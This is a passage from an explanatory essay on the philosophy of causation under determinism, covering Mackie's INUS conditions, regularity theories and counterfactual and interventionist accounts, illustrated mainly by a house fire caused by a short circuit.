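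The other half of the dilemma, that small causes can be interfered with, is a problem only if causes must guarantee their effects. Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, rejects that requirement rather than causation itself. Mackie responded by holding fixed a background that he called the causal field. The larger dispute about causation in physics continues. Norton (2024) argues that metaphysical studies of causation add nothing to the connections scientists discover, while Weaver, in *Causation in Physics*, argues that causation is central to our best fundamental theories.

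### How large the set has to be

Later in the same paper, Russell wrote that the cause of a particular event is "two states of the whole universe". Field (2003) took up his argument in *Causation in a Physical World*. Relativity allows a smaller set. If nothing travels faster than light, everything that can affect an event lies in its past light cone, the set of places and times from which light could have reached it. As in the example of Mary and Sirius, we need the complete state of a sphere around the event's location. At a time t before the event, the sphere's radius is c × t, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

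One second before a curtain catches fire, the sphere containing everything that could affect it at light speed or slower reaches most of the way to the moon. Ten minutes before, the sphere has a radius of about 180 million kilometres and includes the sun. We cannot leave out any part of it, because something there might have interfered. To determine what a rock on a desk will do in the next 0.05 seconds, we would have to specify the exact state of the whole Earth, since light can cross the Earth's diameter in that time. A supernova on the far side of the planet would affect the rock within a second. If the laws of nature allow influences faster than light, even the state of everything in the light cone may not be enough to determine what happens.

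The size of the set depends on what the laws are like. Maudlin (2004) imagined a world with Newton's laws in which particles exert forces on each other only within an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. A particle P is at rest and later moving, and in between only one other particle, Q, comes that close to it. We need very few facts to know that the collision with Q made P move, but one of them is that nothing else came within an angstrom of P, which is one of Mill's negative conditions.

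In our world, a set of conditions large enough to guarantee an outcome includes many things that nobody would call a cause. In Eagle's example, Slim shoots Bruce and Bruce dies. The shot did not guarantee the death, since Sharon might have thrown herself in front of the bullet. To rule out all such interference, a complete physical description must state what was in every place it could have come from. If an empty chair stood where Sharon might have been, the chair is part of the total cause of Bruce's death. Physics alone does not distinguish the chair from the gun, because both belong in the description. The difference matters to anyone who wants to prevent shootings, because they have reason to do something about guns but not about chairs.

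### Why we can usually ignore most of the world

People predict what rocks and ticket machines will do without knowing the state of the Earth. In *Isolation and folk physics*, Elga offers an explanation with two parts, one about forces and one about probability.

The forces that reach a rock from far away are either tiny or nearly constant. The strong and weak nuclear forces fall off sharply beyond atomic distances. Electromagnetic forces reach further, but few large objects around us are strongly charged. Gravity is significant over long distances, but the large masses in our part of the universe do not change quickly, so we can treat their pull as fixed.

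Tiny differences still matter to the exact paths of the rock's molecules, so Elga adds an assumption about probability. Most of the microscopic arrangements a rock might have lead to the same visible behaviour, even if the forces on it change slightly. The laws would still allow a boulder to hover in mid-air if enough air molecules happened to strike it from below, but this is so improbable that we can ignore it.

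Some objects are much more sensitive than rocks. Elga describes a device containing a speck of dust that drifts in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes, the device whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it last moved right. Moving a one-pound rock on the moon by a foot would soon change the whole sequence of sounds. But even if the laws are deterministic, we can treat the device as if it had a 50% chance of beeping each time, and nobody with powers of observation like ours is likely to predict the sounds better. The exact sequence depends on nearly everything for miles around, but the long-run proportion of beeps does not. Similarly, about half the darts thrown at a board with an extremely fine pattern of black and white squares will land on black, unless the players can hit a particular tiny square every time.

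Elga's account is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Russell's argument that everyday causal thinking must be useless. Elga points out that Russell considered only the laws governing how things change and left out the statistical assumptions that people also need. But on Elga's account, small sets of conditions are still not strictly sufficient for their effects, because a supernova or a hovering boulder remains possible. The account explains why people can usually rely on causes that don't guarantee their effects, which is a reason to give up Mill's first premise.

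### Idle members and the hexed salt

Even if we could specify a sufficient set, we would not yet know which of its members mattered. In a 1965 example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, someone casts a spell on table salt and puts it in water, and the salt dissolves. All "hexed" salt dissolves in water under ordinary conditions, so being salt, being hexed and being in water are together sufficient for dissolving, even though the spell has no effect.

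There must be cases like this, because if A is sufficient for B, then A together with anything else is also sufficient for B, a rule logicians call strengthening the antecedent. The conditions for dissolving would still be sufficient if we added the colour of the spoon. The extra condition can also look more relevant than a spell. A drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall before a storm, so conditions that guarantee the storm may include the falling barometer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the barometer does not cause the storm.

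Mill's definition was more careful than the four-step argument. In discussing night and day, he said that the right conditions make up the cause "without the addition of any superfluous circumstance". This would exclude the spell, since salt dissolves without it. But to find out what is superfluous, we have to ask of each condition whether the rest would have been enough without it. A set from which nothing more can be removed is a minimal sufficient condition. Mackie used this concept to explain how a single factor can be a cause.

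This test is harder to apply to a whole light cone. Suppose someone on the other side of the world blinked a second before the curtain caught fire. We can leave out the blink, but we cannot leave out the region where it happened, because the description would then allow a supernova there. We have to replace the blink with something less specific, such as the condition that nothing violent happened in that region.

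Unless we exclude irrelevant conditions, unrelated effects can have the same total cause. If a clock in the same room strikes just as the curtain catches fire, almost the same region of the past guarantees both events. The complete state of that region would then be the total cause of both, even though the short circuit that started the fire had nothing to do with the clock.

Mill was right that the short circuit did not produce the fire alone, and that people who name different conditions may not be disagreeing. An electrician who blames the wiring and an inspector who blames the missing sprinkler can both be right. A full list of the conditions that mattered would also help someone design safer houses, since removing any one of them would have prevented this fire. But suppose the house next door had the same curtains and air, also lacked a sprinkler, and did not burn. An insurer who asks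 why only one house burned needs to hear about the short circuit, because almost everything else on the list is true of both houses.

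## INUS conditions as needed parts of sufficient sets

Mackie kept Mill's long list of conditions but explained how a single item on it, such as the short circuit, can be a cause. He did this using minimal sufficient conditions, which are sufficient sets with no superfluous members.

### The short circuit as an INUS condition

Let P stand for the fire, A for the short circuit, B for flammable material nearby and C for a working sprinkler in the right place, so that not-C is the absence of one. Suppose that A, B and not-C together guarantee a fire and that none of them is superfluous. They then form one minimal sufficient condition. An overturned oil stove (D) and a rug underneath it (E) might form another. If every fire in this house comes about through some such set, we can write:

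P if and only if (A and B and not-C) or (D and E) or further sets.

Each set in the formula is enough for a fire, and no fire occurs unless at least one set is complete.

Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, a name that the philosopher D. C. Stove suggested. The letters come from the phrase "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". The short circuit fits each of them:

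- I: it is insufficient, because it would burn nothing without flammable material.
- N: it is a necessary part of its set, because the flammable material and the missing sprinkler would not start a fire by themselves.
- U: the set is unnecessary, because the oil stove could have started a fire without it.
- S: the set is sufficient, because a fire follows whenever all three members are present.

The word "necessary" is slightly too strong, because a spark from a power tool might have ignited the same material in place of the short circuit. Mackie required only that the rest of the set not be sufficient by itself, so later writers usually read the N as "non-redundant".

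Mackie wrote X for the other members of A's set, AX for A and X together, and Y for all the other sets. A is an INUS condition of P if and only if, for some X and some Y, (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient on its own. Mackie used the phrase "at least an INUS condition" to cover this case and three simpler ones, in which X, Y or both are missing.

| Necessary and sufficient condition for P | What it means for A |
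|---|---|
| (AX or Y) | A needs partners, and P can also come about without A |
| (A or Y) | A is enough alone, but P can also come about without A |
| AX | A needs partners, and P never comes about without A |
| A | A is enough alone, and P never comes about without A |

The yellow fever virus belongs in the third row because nobody gets the disease without it. Mackie suggested that this is why we call the virus "the cause" of yellow fever, but say only that eating sweets "causes" tooth decay.

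### What "A caused P" claims

According to Mackie, someone who says that the short circuit caused the fire is often making four claims:

1. The short circuit is at least an INUS condition of the fire.
2. The short circuit occurred.
3. The other members of its set were present.
4. No complete set without the short circuit in it was present.

The first claim is about what fires in this house depend on, and the other three are about what happened that day. The experts support them by tracing the course of the fire, and anyone who disagrees has to challenge at least one of them. Mackie thought that disproving any of the four claims would often refute a causal statement, though he did not think they were the whole meaning of every such statement.

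The fourth claim allows for two complete sets that share a member. In Mackie's example, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either of these would have lost the match, but the injury belongs to both sets, so we can still say it caused the defeat. It is harder to say what the cause is when two complete sets share no member, or when one set cuts off another.

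All four claims are still true if we let A stand for the flammable material and X for the short circuit and the missing sprinkler, or let A stand for the missing sprinkler and X for the other two factors. Each of the three factors is therefore an INUS condition of the fire, and on this analysis each of them caused it. Mackie accepted this. We may call one factor a predisposing cause and another a triggering cause, but he thought it "quite arbitrary" to treat one needed member of a set as the main cause and another as secondary.

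The whole set guaranteed the fire, and each needed member was a cause. The colour of the walls was not a cause, because the rest of the set would have been enough without it. The analysis therefore separates causes from irrelevant facts, but not from what we ordinarily call background conditions.

Critics think this analysis counts too many things as causes. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a commentary on the 1974 book in which Mackie developed the analysis further, points out that an electrical fire starts only if nobody disconnects the wire. That seems to make every living adult's failure to disconnect it a cause of the fire. When a pot of water boils over a gas flame, the water also counts as a cause of its own boiling, because the analysis doesn't distinguish things that act from things they act on. Mill rejected that distinction, so he would not have objected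 to this result. The unlimited number of negative conditions is a more serious problem, because nobody investigating a fire would accept billions of causes.

The *Notes* also discuss a room with a heater that would raise the temperature by 25° in an hour and a cooler that would lower it by 10°. Both are needed for a rise of exactly 15°, so the cooler is an INUS condition of that rise. Mackie held in 1974 that a factor tends to produce whatever it is an INUS condition of. The example refutes this, since coolers do not tend to warm rooms. It is less damaging to the claim about causes, because the cooler is part of the reason why the rise was 15° and not 25°. What counts as a cause depends on how exactly we describe the outcome. If the outcome is merely that the room got warmer, the heater is enough and the cooler is not needed.

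### The causal field

Which factor we call the cause also depends on what we hold fixed. Mackie thought that the question "What causes influenza?" was incomplete. It may mean "Why do some human beings get influenza while others do not?", in which case the virus is part of the answer. But it may mean "Among people exposed to the virus, why do only some get ill?" The virus does not explain that difference, because everyone in the group was exposed to it.

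Mackie called the background to such a question the causal field, borrowing the idea from the philosopher John Anderson. The outcome occurs in some parts of the field and not in others, and the cause has to distinguish those parts, so it can't be something present throughout the field. "A caused P" is therefore usually short for "A caused P in relation to the field F", and the formula (AX or Y) needs to be necessary and sufficient only within F. If F is human beings, it doesn't matter that the virus fails to produce influenza in rats.

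A claim about one person can change in the same way. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. If we ask why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is his own life, and the radiation may be the cause. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the field is that group of men. The radiation is now part of the background, and the cause must be something else, perhaps an unidentified feature of his constitution. Someone who blames the radiation and someone who blames his constitution may both be right, since their answers conflict only if they are about the same field.

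The experts' field was the history of one house, since they wanted to know why it caught fire on this occasion and not on others. Mackie thought it largely arbitrary whether a lasting feature of the house, such as its flammable material, belongs to the field or counts as one of the conditions, but it cannot be both. If we say that the house burned partly because of its wooden panelling, we imply that it would still have been this house without the panelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* gives a more extreme case from Mackie's 1974 book. We do not normally count a person's birth among the causes of their death, because the field already includes their having been born and lived for a while, but with some ingenuity we could choose a field in which the birth was a cause.

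Mackie also used the field to answer Russell's complaint that a truly sufficient cause would have to include the whole environment. The short circuit and its partners would not have burned the house if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the earth a moment later. Rather than add "no nuclear explosion" and countless other absences to the set, Mackie preferred to say that such an explosion would take us outside the field. The set then only has to be sufficient for a house in roughly ordinary surroundings, and a set of that kind can occur more than once. The field also lets us leave out many of the people who failed to disconnect the wire, since most of them were never in a position to do so. This introduces some vagueness, because nobody specifies a field exactly, but Mackie did not think that it seriously hindered science or everyday investigation.

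### Knowing a cause without knowing its partners

The experts can call the short circuit an INUS condition without listing every member of X or every set in Y, which nobody could do. They claim only that some X and some Y complete the formula. Mackie compared this to knowing that someone is at the door without being able to say who.

The evidence for such a claim can be quite modest. Mackie described dipping a piece of blue litmus paper in a liquid and seeing it turn red. The argument that the dipping caused the change goes as follows:

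1. Some condition is necessary and sufficient for blue litmus paper to turn red, and it consists of factors from a limited range, such as things happening near the paper at the time.
2. Before the dipping the paper was not red, so no sufficient set was complete.
3. After the dipping it was red, so at least one sufficient set was complete.
4. The dipping was the only relevant difference between the two situations.
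5. Any set without the dipping in it would have been complete in both situations or in neither.
6. The set that was complete afterwards must therefore include the dipping.

This is a version of Mill's "method of difference". It shows that the dipping is at least an INUS condition of the change, but not what else the change depends on. Repeating the experiment makes it less likely that something else happened unnoticed at the same moment. We can also start with a rough description of the cause and improve it. For example, people could discover that wine makes them drunk and later find out that the alcohol is responsible.

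But rough descriptions can mislead us. *Determinism and the Method of Difference* (Hofmann and Baumgartner, 2011) describes a lamp with a switch that closes either upwards or downwards. Closing it upwards lights the lamp only if a second switch is closed, and closing it downwards lights the lamp only if a third switch is closed. An experimenter who leaves the second and third switches closed will find that closing the first always lights the lamp, and will conclude that closing it is a cause. But if the third switch is open, closing the first downwards doesn't light the lamp.

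Hofmann and Baumgartner argued that "the first switch is closed" does not belong in any correct formula for the lamp. Closing the first switch together with either one of the others is not enough to light the lamp. A formula that requires both of the others misses occasions when the lamp lights with only one of them closed. If the formula adds that someone flipped the first switch upwards, "closed" becomes redundant. The causes are therefore "closed upwards" and "closed downwards", rather than "closed". They concluded that one successful experiment is never enough, even under perfect conditions, and that the result must stay the same when we vary how we close the switch and how we set the others. Mackie's reasoning is still valid, but its first step is false if the list of factors includes only whether the first switch is closed, because then no condition made up of listed factors is both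 necessary and sufficient for the light.

That first step also assumes a limited form of determinism. Mackie assumed only that this outcome, in this field, has some condition that is both necessary and sufficient, not that every event has a cause. This assumption can be tested in a way that determinism about the whole universe cannot. If two pieces of litmus paper were alike in every factor on our list and only one turned red, we would know that the list was incomplete or that the outcome had no such condition.

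The explosion of Feynman's bomb may have no such condition, if the emission of particles is random. Mackie used the term "INUS condition" only where the sufficient sets, taken together, are also necessary, so the uranium would not be an INUS condition of the explosion, though it helped to cause it. Mackie later conceded that a cause need not guarantee its effect. According to the *Notes*, in his 1974 book he used an example about candy machines to show this, and defined the ordinary idea of a cause as something necessary in the circumstances and "causally prior" to its effect. We should therefore treat the INUS formula as an account of causes whose effects had a sufficient set of conditions, not as a definition of the word "cause".

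### The factory hooters

Even where sufficient sets exist, the original analysis sometimes identifies the wrong causes. In the best-known example, which Mackie himself discussed and adapted from Russell, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. The analysis counts the hooters as a cause of the Londoners' leaving, but both events happen because it is five o'clock.

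A simplified version shows where the analysis goes wrong. Suppose the Manchester hooters sound at five o'clock or during a fire drill in Manchester, and at no other time. Workers in London leave at five o'clock or during a fire drill in London, and at no other time. There are eight possible cases.

| Case | Five o'clock | Manchester drill | London drill | Manchester hooters sound | Londoners leave |
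|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | No |

If the Manchester hooters sound and there is no drill in Manchester, it must be five o'clock, so the Londoners leave (cases 3 and 4). The hooters alone are not enough (case 6), and neither is the absence of a drill (case 8). "Hooters and no Manchester drill" is therefore a minimal sufficient condition of the Londoners' leaving, which makes the hooters an INUS condition of their leaving.

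Mackie replied in 1974 that the analysis was incomplete and that a cause must also be causally prior to its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his final account was that one event is prior to another if there was a time at which the first was fixed and the second was not. The hooters fail this test because the arrival of five o'clock fixes both events together. But if determinism is true, every event was fixed long before it happened, so no event was ever fixed while a later one remained open. Mackie admitted this in a passage quoted in the *Notes*, writing that too much causation "destroys one of its own most characteristic features". A determinist therefore cannot use his reply to the hooters.

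Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed a different solution in 2001, which does not need the idea of fixity. Mackie had required each set to contain no superfluous factors, and they added that the formula must contain no superfluous sets. In our example, by the full formula, the Londoners leave if and only if it is five o'clock, or there is a London drill, or the hooters sound without a Manchester drill. We can delete the last of these sets, because "five o'clock or a London drill" still covers every case in which the Londoners leave. We have to keep "five o'clock", since the formula would otherwise miss case 2, in which the hooters sound at five o'clock during a Manchester drill.

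This solution works only if the world is varied enough. If Manchester never had fire drills, the hooters would sound when and only when it was five o'clock, and either could replace the other in the formula. Graßhoff and May therefore assumed that every effect can come about in at least two ways. The same assumption helps with the direction of causation. We can infer from a complete set of conditions that there will be a fire, but we cannot infer from the fire which set was complete. If there were only one possible set, we could infer each from the other, and the formula would not show which was the cause.

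### Later regularity theories

Other philosophers have tightened the rules further, hoping to explain causation entirely in terms of regularities, meaning facts about which kinds of event occur together. In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, Baumgartner pointed out that impossible conditions trivially count as sufficient for any event. For example, oxygen is never both present and absent, so it is trivially true that whenever it is both, a Mississippi steamer sinks. Baumgartner therefore required that the whole set of conditions occur at some time.

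Artificial factors, such as "either nobody whistles or there is a short circuit", are another problem. If this factor holds while someone is whistling, there must be a short circuit. Whistling, this factor, flammable material and a missing sprinkler therefore guarantee a fire together, but would not do so without the whistling. The *Notes* use an example of this form to argue that almost anything can be an INUS condition. Hofmann and Baumgartner exclude the artificial factor by requiring every way in which a factor can hold to be compatible with the other members of its set. This factor can hold because nobody whistles, which is incompatible with someone whistling.

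In 1971 Jaegwon Kim objected more generally that two different causal formulas can fit exactly the same regularities. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, replied in part by assuming that the real world's causal structure is not ambiguous. On their view, ambiguity arises because philosophers' examples contain so few factors. If we add more factors and let them vary, one of the rival formulas will drop out. A genuine cause is one that stays in the formula however many factors we add.

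De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, showed that adding factors does not always help. A heating system can illustrate the structure, which De Souter gives in letters. A boiler runs if someone starts it by hand, or if the mains power is on and a timer goes off. A room gets warm if someone lights a stove, or if the power is on, the boiler is running and a valve is open. Now compare two formulas for when the room gets warm:

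- Someone lights the stove, or the power is on and the boiler is running and the valve is open.
- Someone lights the stove, or the power is on and someone started the boiler by hand and the valve is open, or the boiler is running and nobody started it by hand and the valve is open.

The two formulas always agree, because a boiler that nobody started by hand runs only if the power is on. The second formula also contains no superfluous factors or sets, yet it implies that not starting the boiler by hand can help warm the room. De Souter argued that the example cannot be too simple, because each way of running the boiler or warming the room already has its own factor that can vary freely.

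De Souter's solution was to add a rule that Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang had proposed for other reasons. Under this rule, if some of the factors in a formula determine whether the outcome occurs, the formula may not include any others. The stove, the power, the boiler and the valve determine whether the room is warm. The second formula also includes how the boiler started, so the rule excludes that formula. De Souter has not proved that the rule selects the right formula in every sufficiently complex case, but neither analysis nor computer simulation has produced a counterexample.

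These theories remain deterministic, since they require the same causes to have the same effects. De Souter notes that they also underlie research methods in political science and medicine. One study found that hospitals' outreach to their own patients may increase the number who start hepatitis C treatment, but only when combined with something else, such as visits to external medical sites. A search for a single cause that worked everywhere could have missed this.

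It is less clear that the theories achieve their philosophical aim of explaining causation without using causal ideas. Andreas and Günther built on Baumgartner's work to produce a theory that gives the expected answers in more of the standard puzzle cases. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also showed that neither theory can both avoid causal ideas and be applied to the puzzle cases philosophers usually discuss. This matters less for the question of whether the short circuit or the whole set caused the fire, since even an account that takes some causal ideas for granted can answer it.

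### The enemy from within

Hoefer objects that everyday sets of conditions are hardly ever sufficient, even if determinism is true. For example, striking a match, its being dry and the presence of oxygen are together supposed to guarantee a flame. Some threats to this set come from outside, such as a high wind or a splash of water, and Hoefer calls these enemies "from without". We could add their absence to the set, but the list might never end. We could instead put them outside the causal field, but describing the field as "nothing prevents the match from lighting" uses a causal idea to define a cause. "Circumstances are normal" avoids this problem but is very vague.

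The threat "from within" is the microscopic state of the match and its immediate surroundings. The laws of physics allow an ice cube to grow in a gin and tonic while the drink gets hotter, if the molecules start in exactly the right arrangement. This is extremely unlikely, but Hoefer argues that similar failures may be common. He describes a brand of matches that often produce sparks but no flame. If about 30% of strikes fail, and the failures don't differ from the successes in any everyday respect, the difference may lie only in the microscopic details. In that case, striking, dryness and oxygen are not sufficient for a flame, so striking is not an INUS condition of it.

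If determinism is true, adding a further condition that the microscopic details do not rule out a flame would make the striking, dryness and oxygen redundant. Details that do not rule out a flame would guarantee one, so the new condition would be sufficient by itself. Hoefer concludes that INUS conditions are incompatible with deterministic laws at the microscopic level. This is awkward for an analysis that assumes each outcome it covers has a sufficient condition. The sufficient condition that determinism supplies is a condition of countless particles, while investigators name factors such as matches and short circuits.

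Hoefer sees no good argument for the reply that there is always some everyday difference between the matches that light and those that do not. A manufacturer might trace some failures to thin patches in the coating, but determinism does not imply that every failure has such an explanation. A defender could instead limit the field to statistically typical arrangements of molecules, in the spirit of Elga's account of rocks. This would exclude the growing ice cube, but not failures that occur in 30% of strikes.

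A third reply is to apply the analysis to the particles. The microscopic state that guarantees the flame includes the movement of the match head against the box. Without that movement, the rest of the state would probably not guarantee a flame. The striking is therefore not redundant, unlike singing a song while striking the match. It only looks redundant because the extra condition already includes it in microscopic detail. But the description would also have to cover everything else that could have interfered, so the sufficient sets would again be enormous, as in the previous section, and would have far more needed parts than anyone would call causes.

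It seems better to drop the requirement that the set guarantee the outcome. Striking a dry match in air makes a flame much more likely, and a short circuit beside dry curtains may make a fire almost certain. We can still ask whether each factor was needed, as the experts did when they concluded that the house would not have caught fire without the short circuit.

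## Difference-making and what would have happened otherwise

When the experts conclude that the house would not have caught fire without the short circuit, they treat the short circuit as a difference-maker, meaning that if it had been absent or different, the outcome would have been too. They can do this without listing conditions that guarantee a fire. Kment (2010) points out in *Causation: Determination and Difference-Making* that Hume first defined a cause by regular succession: whenever something like the cause occurs, something like the effect follows. Hume then added, as if merely rephrasing this, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This is a different idea, because it concerns what the effect needed rather than what is enough to produce it. Most philosophers worked with regular succession until 1973, when David Lewis built a theory on Hume's second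 definition in a short paper called *Causation*.

### Counterfactual dependence

Lewis held that when two events C and E both occurred, E counterfactually depends on C if E would not have occurred without C. To check this, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which C does not occur. In the closest worlds without the short circuit, the sprinkler is still missing, the oil stove is still upright, and nothing sets the house on fire. The fire therefore depends on the short circuit. Lewis counted C as a cause of E if E depends on C directly or through a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. He needed the chains because a backup cause could have produced E even if C had not occurred.

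The definition also needs some restrictions, including that C and E must be distinct events. In *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation*, Jäger gives the example of a player hitting the bullseye on a dartboard. If the player had not hit the bullseye, they would not have hit the board's centre circle, but these are the same event, so neither caused the other.

We also have to avoid reasoning backwards from the imagined change. Suppose you return Susy's book today, as you promised. If you hadn't, she would be disappointed. But someone who knows you never break a promise might say that if you hadn't returned it today, you and Susy must have agreed on a later date. On that reading, your earlier agreement depends on today's return, even though returning the book cannot have caused it. Lewis excluded such "backtracking" readings.

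### Interventions

James Woodward, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, based a similar account on experiments. He described causes and effects as variables, which can take different values. Let S be 1 if the short circuit occurs and 0 if it does not, and let F be 1 if the house catches fire and 0 if it does not. Roughly, S is a cause of F if an intervention that changed S would change F, perhaps with some other variables held fixed. An intervention on S has to meet three main conditions:

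- It sets the value of S, overriding whatever normally determines it.
- It affects F only by way of S, if at all.
- It is independent of the other causes of F.

A circuit breaker that cut the power to the faulty wire would have come close to an intervention on the short circuit. Demolishing the house that morning would also have prevented the short circuit, but it would have removed the curtains too, so we could not learn from it whether the short circuit mattered.

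On this account, the Manchester hooters do not cause the London workers to leave, because the workers would still go home if someone silenced the hooters at five o'clock. However, Woodward's conditions use causal words such as "affects", so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. Woodward accepted this because he wanted to clarify what causal claims commit us to and how we test them, not to define causation in other terms. An intervention also does not have to be something a person could carry out.

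### A different present in a deterministic world

Both accounts depend on what would have happened if some fact had been different. This is a special problem under determinism, because the past and the laws together guarantee every present fact. If the short circuit had not occurred, then either the past would have been different or something would have broken a law.

The two-bit world shows the choice. In history A, the state is (1, 0) at time 0 and (0, 1) at time 1. Suppose y had been 0 at time 1 and x had stayed the same, making the state (0, 0). The law permits (0, 0) at time 1 only in history D, where the state at time 0 was also (0, 0). If we keep the actual past, (1, 0) has to turn into (0, 0), which the law forbids. Either way, the state is (0, 0) at every later time.

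In 1979 Lewis proposed that we keep nearly all of the past and accept a "small miracle", a slight violation of the actual laws. Kment explains the idea using the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear catastrophe." Suppose Nixon was on the first floor of the White House and the button was on the second. We could keep the past exactly as it was until the moment he presses the button, but then he would have to vanish from one floor and reappear on the other, which would be a big miracle. In the worlds Lewis considered closest to ours, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain a minute earlier, he decides to walk upstairs, and everything afterwards follows the actual laws. The miracle violates our laws, but not the laws of the possible world in which it happens.

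Small miracles take time to produce large changes, so the last minute or so before the imagined event also has to be different. Jonathan Bennett called this interval a "ramp". It can create dependence without causation, as in an example from Peter Lipton that Kment discusses. A hydrogen bomb explodes in Detroit at noon, and the pressure wave destroys Ann Arbor at 12:03. Once the bomb has exploded, only a big miracle could save Ann Arbor, so the closest worlds in which Ann Arbor survives are those without the explosion. So if Ann Arbor had survived, Detroit would have survived too, even though the destruction of Ann Arbor did not cause the destruction of Detroit.

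Lewis hoped to avoid such results by pointing out that a ramp can usually take many forms. If someone had not caught a ball, they might have noticed it late, the thrower might have thrown it harder, or the wind might have changed, so no particular earlier event depends on the catch. This reply works for the ball but not for Ann Arbor, because every small miracle that saves the city seems to prevent the explosion.

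Jäger describes another case, without ramps, in which the laws of a world make its two halves mirror images of each other at every moment. If someone in one half had not clapped, their mirror image would not have clapped either. Yet earlier events in the mirror image's own half fully caused its clap. Some philosophers doubt that such a world is possible, so Jäger also uses Gauss's law from real physics, which relates the electric flux through a closed surface to the charge inside it at the same moment.

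The main alternative to small miracles keeps the laws intact and lets the whole past differ. According to Jäger, in a world with continuous laws the past would generally have to differ only microscopically until shortly before the imagined event. The disadvantage is that tiny facts about the remote past then depend on what happens today. If the short circuit had not occurred, some particles a billion years ago would have been in slightly different places. Nobody thinks the short circuit caused their positions, so supporters of this view have to deny that dependence is always enough for causation, or count only large-scale effects. The two-bit world has no microscopic details to adjust, so its past would have to differ visibly.

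The choice of approach makes little difference for the fire. Whether we imagine a tiny violation of the laws or a slightly different past, the wire does not short, the sprinkler is still missing and the house does not burn. Determinism makes it harder to say exactly which worlds to consider, but the experts' counterfactual can still be true.

### Whether determinism is about the wrong kind of condition

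Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett went further and argued that determinism has little bearing on which causal claims are true. In their chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Free Will* (2011), they answer the worry that if conditions at the beginning of a deterministic universe already settled every event, nobody in it really causes anything.

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, ask what supports a claim such as "Betty's tripping Arthur caused him to fall." They put causal necessity first, which means that in every world roughly similar to ours in which Arthur falls, Betty tripped him. Causal sufficiency comes next, and means that in every such world in which Betty trips him, he falls. They also expect both events to have actually happened, each to be logically possible without the other, and the cause to precede the effect. They think people often confuse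 necessity with sufficiency, and that this explains much of the worry about determinism.

Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Determinism is a thesis about sufficiency: given the laws, the complete state of the universe at one time is sufficient for its state at any later time.
2. Causal claims are mainly about what was necessary for an effect.
3. Knowing that an earlier state was sufficient for an event does not tell us what was necessary for it.
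4. Determinism therefore has little bearing on which causal claims are true.

The blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2010) summarises their main example. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the big bang was sufficient for Kennedy's death in 1963. But Kennedy could still have died that day if the early universe had been slightly different, so that exact state was not necessary. Oswald's pulling the trigger is a much better candidate for a cause. A commenter objected that someone else could have killed Kennedy, so the trigger pull was not strictly necessary either. The blogger conceded this but suggested that the trigger pull comes closer to being necessary if we consider only worlds fairly similar to ours. Mackie's phrase "necessary in the circumstances" expresses the same idea.

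The first premise needs a small correction. On Earman's definition, determination runs in both directions, so an earlier complete state is necessary as well as sufficient for a later one. In the two-bit world, only (1, 0) at time 0 leads to (0, 1) at time 1. But causal claims are usually about partial facts, such as Kennedy's death, which is a tiny part of the state of the universe. Determinism does not make the complete earlier state necessary for these. At time 1, x is 0 in both history A and history D, so this fact did not require the complete state (1, 0) at time 0. It required only that y be 0 at time 0, because the new x copies the old y.

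A more difficult objection comes from Hoefer's housefly example, which suggests that a tiny change to the early universe might have led to a world in which Kennedy was never born. It may well be that without that exact early state, Kennedy would not have died in 1963. The early state would then pass Lewis's test.

Taylor and Dennett can reply because they define necessity differently. They choose a set of worlds similar to ours and hold it fixed, then ask whether the supposed cause is present in every world in the set where the effect occurs. Suppose that in one world Oswald shoots Kennedy just as he did in ours, but a leaf on another continent lies an inch further to the left. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, that world also had a slightly different state just after the big bang. As long as the set includes it, the exact early state of our world was not necessary for Kennedy's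 death. The answer depends on which worlds we include, and Taylor and Dennett accept that similarity is vague, but it would be strange to exclude a world from a murder investigation because of the position of a leaf.

### Finding causes by elimination

The second premise, that causal claims are mainly about necessity, is easier to challenge. Kment argues that difference-making is only a test for causes, not what makes causal claims true. The test works because we assume that, in a deterministic world, all the causes of an event together guarantee it. Suppose a cake made with ingredients A, B and C tastes chalky, while one made the same way with only B and C does not. Like the litmus paper experiment, this is a case of Mill's method of difference. All the causes of the chalky taste together guaranteed it, but B and C did not, so if nothing else relevant differed, A must have been one of the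 causes.

Kment compares this with a detective who proves that the butler did it by showing that everyone else has an alibi. The detective's evidence is almost entirely about the other suspects, and the baker likewise needs to know very little about A. If the baker knows enough about B and C to say how a second cake would taste, they can use counterfactual reasoning instead of baking it as an experiment.

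The test needs adjusting when facts from before the supposed cause already guarantee the effect, as they always do under determinism. Suppose Fred insults his boss, who fires him a week later. The state of the world just before the insult guaranteed the dismissal, whether or not the insult contributed to it. Kment therefore asks whether the earlier facts guaranteed the dismissal in some way other than by guaranteeing the insult. We can find out by changing those facts just enough that the insult no longer follows and checking whether the dismissal still does. A small miracle makes this kind of change, which lets Kment explain why Lewis's way of choosing worlds is useful.

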